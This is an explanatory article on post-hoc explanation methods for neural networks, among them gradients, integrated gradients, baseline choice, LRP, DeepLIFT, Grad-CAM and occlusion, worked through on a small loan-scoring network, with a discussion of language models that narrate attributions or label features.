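# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks and the use of language models to describe them

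## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a neural network's behaviour produced after training, without changing the network's design. Most such explanations concern a single output, such as the risk score that a lender's network gave to one applicant. Many consist of attributions, which are numbers that state how much each part of the input contributed to that output. The methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that exists because large networks do more arithmetic than anyone can follow. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) lists, among the people who want explanations, developers who debug a model, professionals who decide whether to follow its advice, people whose lives it affects, and regulators. Few of them can make much use of the numbers alone, so researchers have begun to use language models,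 the kind of network behind chatbots, to put the numbers into sentences and to describe what the internal parts of a network respond to.

### Networks, gradients and tokens

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called input features (such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image), and returns one or more numbers. It computes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

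The training algorithm sets the weights by measuring the network's error on known examples (the loss) and shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It finds that direction from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A procedure called backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers. It can also compute the rate at which an output changes with each input feature. This takes little compute, and many explanation methods start from these rates.

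A language model is a network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network produces a logit for every token that could come next. The model writes by adding one token at a time. In this subject, a language model can be the target model, meaning the network whose behaviour someone wants explained, or it can be the tool that writes the explanation of another target model, which may be a small network with a dozen inputs.

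### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's network has three yes/no inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: a missed payment (x1), high debt (x2) and a short credit history (x3). Its output is a risk score:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5 ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)

The network has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1), and there are only eight possible applicants.

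| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | Short history (x3) | h1 | h2 | Risk score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Either a missed payment or high debt raises the score from 0 to 1, and having both raises it no further. A short credit history adds 0.5, but only if there is also a missed payment.

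For the applicant with a missed payment and high debt but a long credit history, removing either the missed payment or the debt alone leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Anyone who tests the inputs one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated this problem with a two-input network that behaves like the first part of the formula, and noted that the gradient fails there too because it is zero when both inputs are present. Even when the network is fully known, there is more than one defensible answer to how much the missed payment contributed. Explanation methods give different results partly because they treat this question differently.

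### Explaining a model afterwards or building a readable one

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that people can read directly. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) give the linear model as the simplest case: y = a0 + k1x1 + k2x2 + …, where the size and sign of each coefficient show how its input affects the prediction. They add that even this reading becomes unreliable when the inputs are correlated. Linear models are also limited in the relationships they can represent, and none can reproduce the eight scores above. If a linear model gives 0 to the applicant with a clean record, 1 for a missed payment alone and 1 for high debt alone, it must give 2 for both together.

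Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability differ in where the readable part sits. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a model intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A concept bottleneck model meets this test because it first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A heatmap drawn over an image afterwards fails the test because the network's output would be the same without it.

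Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She says that explaining opaque models could cause catastrophic harm. Liao and Varshney partly agree. They write that readable models can match opaque ones on well-structured data with meaningful inputs, but that developers often choose opaque models because they are more accurate on the developers' data, need less manual preparation, or are available off the shelf. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that someone has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention weights, the numbers by which many language models weigh tokens against each other. Researchers had treated these weights as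 built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on them.

Rudin's advice seems sound for a loan model with thirty columns, but it helps less with a large language model that people already use. Gao and colleagues are hopeful about newer readable designs for language, though they also report that strict concept bottlenecks can lose information the task needs, and that the evidence for some other designs comes from fairly small models.

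### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) illustrates the difference with a spam filter. A global explanation lists the words and patterns that make the filter more likely to label an email as spam, such as "free", "winner" or a run of exclamation marks. A local explanation identifies the phrases, perhaps "claim your prize", that led the filter to flag a particular email.

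The table of eight scores is a complete global explanation of the loan network. With thirty yes/no inputs, the same table would have more than a billion rows. Global explanations of large models therefore have to be approximate. Researchers might train a small decision tree to imitate the model, or average local explanations over many cases. Local explanations are easier to produce, but an explanation of one case may not hold for another. In the loan network, a short credit history raises the score for applicants who have also missed a payment, but not for other applicants.

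### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the target model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two. The applicant with high debt and a short credit history has a score of 1, and would have the same score without the short history. The short history can act only through h2, which is zero for this applicant. A loan officer would still readily accept the wrong explanation that the debt and the short history both raised the score.

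When people rely on an explanation, the most harmful kind is one that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They also explain why an explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because the explanations would look more sensible when the model was right, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate faithfulness also fails, because they would need to understand the model already, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

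Anyone can check a claim about the loan network against its formula, but nobody can directly observe a large network's decision process. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Sun treats usefulness to the reader as a separate property that needs its own tests. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than search for a counterexample, since one can always be found.

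### Four questions and the methods that answer them

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the person wanted to know. Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 questions about AI systems that they and their collaborators compiled from interviews with 20 designers working on 16 applications. It includes "why this prediction?", "how could the prediction be different?" and "what if this input changed?", as well as questions about accuracy and the source of the data. Engineers and researchers also ask about the network's internals and about individual training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that separate communities worked on attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components, but used much the same techniques: changing something and watching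 the output, following gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one.

Input attributions score how much each input mattered. For text, they are a list of scores, one per token; for an image, researchers usually draw them as a heatmap called a saliency map. Some methods use gradients. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual input. Other methods remove or alter inputs. Shapley values, for example, average the effect of adding an input to every possible combination of the other inputs. A single score per input poorly represents effects that two inputs produce only together, such as the extra 0.5 for a missed payment combined with a short history. Sun describes methods that address this by scoring pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases.

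An applicant who has been refused a loan may care more about what change would alter the output. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The method looks for the smallest change that leads to the desired result, although being given several different changes may be more useful to the applicant.

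A counterfactual can differ sharply from an attribution. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score of 1 or more, and an applicant has all three marks against them. Removing the short history lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, so it contributed to the score, but the lender still refuses. No single change reverses the refusal, because the applicant needs to be free of both the missed payment and the high debt. Readers may also take more from a counterfactual than it supports. If a bank balance of a certain size would have been enough, most people will assume that a larger one would be too, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such intuitive readings can be invalid for complex models.

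Researchers find out which internal parts of a network produced an output by intervening on those parts directly. Setting h2 to zero for the applicant with all three marks lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, so h2 accounts for the last half point. The parts are harder to identify in large networks, because the concepts a network uses may not correspond to single neurons. A learned feature is a direction in the network's activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons, that responds to something recognisable.

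The usual tool for finding learned features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained on the activations of the model being explained. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is one learned feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps few coefficients active. This objective does not require the features to be the ones the model computes with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that a feature can be easy to interpret, or useful for steering a model, without being part of the mechanism that produced the behaviour. SAEs are also not always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits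 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers gave as sparse a description as SAE features did, and that about a hundred of them were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

The remaining question is which training examples shaped an output. It does not arise for the loan network, because its weights were chosen by hand. For a trained model, the direct method is to delete an example, retrain and compare, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of training example z on a query z′ is ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the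 loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether high influence scores picked out those sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. For facts, at most 35 percent contained the fact, and many of the others mentioned only one of the two things it connects.

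### Where a language model comes in

All these methods produce numbers. Language models are used at two points, one of which is after another method has computed the scores. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares several systems that write a few connected sentences about a prediction from attributions calculated beforehand. The language model in this role is the narrator, and its text is a narrative. For example, the prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) gives the narrator a description of the data set and the task, the predicted probability, and a table that lists each input with its attribution, its value in this case and its average value. The narrator never inspects the target model, so if the attributions are unfaithful, a narrative that reports them accurately will be unfaithful too.

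Language models can also describe what the thousands of neurons or learned features inside a network respond to. People used to write these labels by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate the labelling for graphs that trace how internal parts contributed to an output. *ADAG* (2026) goes further with a system that traces the parts, groups them and describes the groups without human help. The risk is that a label fits the cases the language model was given but fails on others. If the language model were given h1's activity only for the applicant with no marks against them, it might reasonably call the neuron a detector of spotless applications, but h1 is just as active for an applicant with a short credit history.

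## Computing attributions from gradients and relevance propagation

The applicant with all three marks against them has a risk score of 1.5. Dividing that score among the three inputs takes the least computation when we start from the gradient, which needs one backward pass. The gradient has well-known faults, and researchers have proposed methods that correct one or another of them, usually with more computation. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, unlike methods that only alter the inputs and observe the output.

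### The gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, read image classifiers the way people read the coefficients of a linear model, by approximating the network near one image x₀ with a linear function. If S is the score for the class of interest, then

S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" computes w, the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, in a single backward pass and takes the absolute value of each entry. A colour pixel has three entries, one per channel, so the method keeps the largest. A bright pixel in the resulting saliency map is one where a small change would move the class score a lot.

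Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 contest to draw boxes around objects. Boxes derived from their gradient maps had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels. The maps evidently contain information about location. The researchers also used a colour-segmentation algorithm to find the rest of each object, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part.

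The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. For the loan applicant with no marks against them, the gradient is (1, 1, 0). A missed payment or high debt would raise this applicant's score, but neither is present and the score is zero. Multiplying each entry by the input's value gives a measure closer to contribution, called gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (0, 0, 0) for the spotless applicant. In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up to the output exactly.

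The gradient-times-input attributions don't add up to the change in score for the applicant at (1, 1, 1). They equal the gradient, (0.5, 0, 0.5), because every input is 1, so they total 1 instead of 1.5. The high debt gets 0 because the unit h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is saturated. The quantity inside the brackets is −1, so the unit's output stays at zero if either input changes a little, and no gradient passes through it. Yet h1 fell from 1 to 0 when the marks appeared, which added a full point to the score. Gradient times input leaves out that point and counts the half point from h2 twice, because it ignores the constant −1 inside h2.

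Smooth functions can saturate too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both the gradient and gradient times input make x look almost irrelevant.

### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps also tend to look speckled. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between them. Suppose the loan network's inputs could take any value between 0 and 1. With x1 at 0.5 and x3 at 0, raising x2 from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient for x2 drops from 1 to 0.

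In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues proposed to average the map over noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that noise of about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the sharpest maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the same technique with noise of 5 to 20 percent and about 50 noisy copies, which takes about 50 backward passes instead of one.

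A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* notes that nobody is certain whether the speckle is an artefact or reflects something the network has learned. If the network has learned it, averaging hides it. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. This interpretation no longer holds if the user averages absolute values instead.

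SmoothGrad also does not fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the region where the unit is active. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the noise would have to push x1 + x2 below 1. With noise at 20 percent of the input range, this happens in about one copy in 5,000, so an average over 50 copies almost always still gives the high debt an attribution of zero.

### Integrated gradients

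Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following the gradient all the way from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it for an input x and a baseline x′ as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. With the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the applicant (1, 1, 1), all three inputs rise together. On the first half of the line h1 is active and h2 is zero, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0). On the second half h1 is zero and h2 is active, so the gradient is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Averaging the two halves gives the attributions:

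- missed payment: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- high debt: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- short history: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The attribution for the high debt now includes its effect before the unit saturated. The attributions add up to 1.5, the applicant's score minus the baseline's score of 0. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that has a gradient at almost every point on the line. It holds because the output's rate of change at each point is the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient for that input times the input's rate of change. Integrating this sum along the line gives the total change in the output.

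In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 and a baseline of zeros, this is gradient times input, and the attributions total 1. Five steps give (0.7, 0.4, 0.3), totaling 1.4, and 25 steps give (0.74, 0.48, 0.26), totaling 1.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if they differ noticeably.

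The check takes almost no computation, but it can understate the error. In the five-step result, the attribution for the short history is 0.05 too high and those for the other two inputs are too low, so the errors partly cancel in the total. The check also cannot detect a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find faults in real models. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. These are hand-picked successes, so they don't establish how often the method would miss a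 fault or suggest one that isn't there.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines what the attributions explain. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with someone whose only mark is high debt, at (0, 1, 0). Debt is the same in both cases, so the factor x2 − x′2 is zero and so is debt's attribution. Debt alone switches off the unit h1, which therefore stays off along the whole line. Only h2 changes, halfway along. The attributions are (0.25, 0, 0.25), which sum to 0.5, the applicant's score of 1.5 minus the baseline's score of 1.

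Both sets of attributions are correct. Those computed from the baseline (0, 0, 0) account for the difference between the applicant's score of 1.5 and a spotless applicant's score of 0. Those computed from (0, 1, 0) account for the half point by which the applicant's score exceeds that of someone who only has high debt. The missed payment's attribution falls from 0.75 to 0.25 because the second baseline already includes high debt, which has the same effect through h1 that the missed payment could have had. Reporting an attribution of 0.75 for the missed payment is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

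Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions measured against it would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image as the baseline for pictures and all-zero embeddings for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a token. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue the choice works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

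Their advice on images has not held up well. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and receives no credit, even if the object is a black cat. Sarpong and Commey consider the black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy of the image or the average image. Another option, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. If the lender gave equal weight to the two baselines above, the result would be (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which adds up to the applicant's score minus the average baseline score of 0.5. Averaging removes the dependence on a single arbitrary baseline, but the result depends on which data the baselines come from.

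The line between baseline and input can also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. The loan calculation, for example, relies on the network's output for half a missed payment. Two networks could give the same outputs for all eight possible applicants but receive different attributions because they behave differently between those points.

### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, meaning properties that any good method should have, because they could not devise an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the test inputs. Besides completeness, they relied on these:

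- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient fails on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2 but is flat at x = 2.
- **Dummy.** A feature that the function does not depend on receives zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, whatever their weights.
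- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

Integrated gradients has all these properties, but so do some other methods. Any path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total. If the path from (0, 0, 0) first raises the debt to 1 and then raises the other two inputs together, the loan applicant's attributions are (0.25, 1, 0.25) instead of (0.75, 0.5, 0.25). The 2017 paper argued that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and that among these only the straight-line path also preserves symmetry.

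*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts counterexamples that other researchers found to both steps. The first step relied on a theorem about dividing costs among the participants in a project, which does not carry over directly to machine learning. The second relied on the symmetry axiom, which requires less than the argument assumed. The axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others.

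Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding axioms. Under one of them, no attribution can be negative if no input lowers the output as it moves from its baseline to its actual value. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over paths on which each input moves in only one direction. Shapley values are one example. Among methods that use a single such path, integrated gradients is the only one that both preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

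Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise integrated gradients by how it treats products. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x1 and 1/101 to x2, whereas Shapley values split it evenly. Nothing about the network makes the first division the right one, though some people will find it more sensible. They think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

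Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the method's attributions also vary gradually as the model changes, the remainder is small whenever the model is close to linear. This explains why different methods often agree and suggests that they may share the weaknesses of gradient times input. But the bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature, so it is of little use for a ReLU network, where all the curvature is in sharp bends. For example, in a network with only two such bends, the high debt gets 0 from gradient times input and 0.5 from integrated gradients.

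### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients requires tens or hundreds of passes through the network. Two older methods need only about one, because they replace the gradient with a rule for distributing credit backward layer by layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one contributed. In the basic rule that Sarpong and Commey give, unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j above it, where xᵢ is its activation and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. Its relevance is

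Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed into j. The relevance in each layer adds up to the same total, a property called conservation.

For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the output's relevance is 1.5. Because h1 is zero, it contributes nothing, and all 1.5 goes to h2. One layer down, x1 and x3 each contribute 1 to h2, so each receives half of h2's relevance, or 0.75. The result, (0.75, 0, 0.75), has the right total but still assigns no relevance to the high debt, because the rule uses only the current activations and has no baseline at which h1 was active. This calculation ignores the constants in the formula. If they are included, the inputs receive (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same as gradient times input, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the constants.

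The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99 to a unit with relevance 1, the denominator is 0.01 and the inputs receive 100 and −99. A common variant adds a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.01, the shares become 50 and −49.5, which are less extreme but add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and researchers have since adapted the rules to transformers.

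DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in the paper with the two-input example, does use a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each unit changes. For a nonlinear unit, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the unit's input. Between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the input to h1 falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, where the gradient was 0. The missed payment and the debt each lowered the input to h1 by 1, so each lowered its output by 0.5 and raised the score by 0.5. The same steps for h2 give 0.25 each to the missed payment and the short history.

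The totals match integrated gradients exactly because the loan network has a single layer of nonlinear units and each unit's ratio equals its average gradient along the straight line. In deeper networks, the two methods can differ.

| Method | Baseline | Missed payment | High debt | Short history | Total | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
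| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 20–300 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20–300 |
| LRP, constants ignored | none | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |

The lower cost comes at the expense of implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function in different ways:

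- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT as implementation-invariant under the Rescale rule in one comparison and as only conditionally invariant in another. The example uses the Rescale rule on an ordinary ReLU network, so the 2017 objection still holds. Its practical importance depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who wants to know how this network reached its answer may accept that another network with the same outputs would get a different explanation, but someone auditing only the outputs should not.

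### Grad-CAM

A map with a score for every pixel is hard to read, and someone who looks at a photograph usually wants to know which region mattered. Grad-CAM answers this for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and later layers have coarser grids. The method takes the feature maps Aᵏ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes a weight for each channel k by averaging the gradient of the class score f over the Z cells of the grid:

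αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, the software enlarges L to the size of the image and draws it as a heatmap. All this takes one backward pass.

The map is coarse because it has only one value per cell. If the last layer reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, each cell stands for a 32 × 32 pixel block, and enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a target should cover at least four cells, two in each direction, for the map's peak to fall reliably inside it. On a 7 × 7 grid, that is about 8 percent of the image. In the paper's experiments, adding a finer layer began to help when targets covered fewer than about 3.3 to 4.5 cells.

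Averaging the gradient loses further detail because it gives a channel the same weight everywhere, even if the channel matters to the class in only one corner of the image. HiResCAM, a variant, keeps the gradient at each cell and multiplies it by the activation there. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 859 brain scans with marked tumours. They divided the share of the heatmap that fell inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map would score 1. Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02, while their own method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradient, scored 2.19 on the same single layer. The differences were smaller on everyday photographs with larger objects. These scores measure agreement with human markings, so even a perfectly faithful map would score badly if the network relied on tissue around the tumour.

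HiResCAM has no advantage over Grad-CAM when the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling, as the last block of many networks does. The gradient is then identical in every cell of a channel, so the two methods produce the same map. A finer map has to come from an earlier layer, whose features are closer to edges and textures than to whole objects.

### Images, tables and text

For images, Sarpong and Commey recommend Grad-CAM or HiResCAM to locate a region and integrated or expected gradients for individual pixels. Pixel maps usually need smoothing, or grouping into regions, before people can read them. Grad-CAM is a reasonable first choice for a large object in a photograph. For a small lesion, a last-layer map may be too coarse, and a finer layer or a pixel-level method with a blurred baseline is more suitable.

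Methods that remove or alter inputs, such as Shapley values, are preferred for tabular data, partly because many models for such data are collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. If the model is a neural network, integrated gradients works well as long as the baseline means something to the reader, such as a typical approved applicant. Its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, which is useful when the score itself matters, as with an insurance premium. Correlated columns, such as income and debt, need care because the straight line from the baseline to the input may pass through combinations that no real person has.

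Attribution methods for text include integrated gradients on the token embeddings, DeepLIFT and versions of LRP designed for transformers. The analyst adds up the scores across the entries of each embedding to get one number per token. The analyst also has to choose whether to report scores for tokens, words or phrases, since scores for different units are not comparable. Scores for individual tokens or words handle combinations such as "not good" poorly. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as an open problem because the output is a sequence instead of a single score, and because repeated passes through a very large model take a lot of computation.

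Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report, whatever its data. It covers the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or sampling scheme. It also covers the axioms that hold, the approximation error, the results of a test such as randomising the network's weights, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Their sample entry for an image classifier lists the score before conversion to a probability as the output, a baseline blurred by 30 pixels, 200 steps, and an error below 1 percent compared with a run of 2,000 steps.

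The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, but it would prevent a common mistake. When two methods give different attributions for a prediction, people often conclude that one method is wrong or the model is unstable. The two sets of integrated gradients for the loan applicant differ on the missed payment and the high debt, even though the network, applicant and method are the same. The analysts cannot conclude anything about the network from this difference until they have used the same output, features and baseline.

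## Computing attributions by removing or changing inputs

A lender that buys its risk scores from another company cannot compute gradients because it has no access to the network, but it can change an application, resubmit it and compare the scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods work this way and differ in how they remove inputs, which output they observe, and how they turn the observations into attributions. These methods work on any model, but they may need to run it thousands of times to explain one output.

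### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion removes one input at a time and records how far the output falls. For the applicant with all three marks, removing a mark means setting it to 0. Without the missed payment the score falls from 1.5 to 1, without the high debt it stays at 1.5, and without the short history it falls to 1. The attributions are (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same as gradient times input, and they add up to 1 instead of 1.5. They leave out the full point from the first part of the formula, because either a missed payment or high debt is enough to add it and occlusion removes only one at a time. They count the half point from the second part twice, because removing either the missed payment or the short history takes it away.

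For an image, the software slides a grey square across it and records the class score at each position. With a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 pixels, a 224 × 224 image needs 441 runs of the network. If the network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, covering only one of them may not lower the score much.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. Their method multiplies the image I by random masks M₁, …, M_N, runs the network on each result, and gives pixel λ the score

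S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

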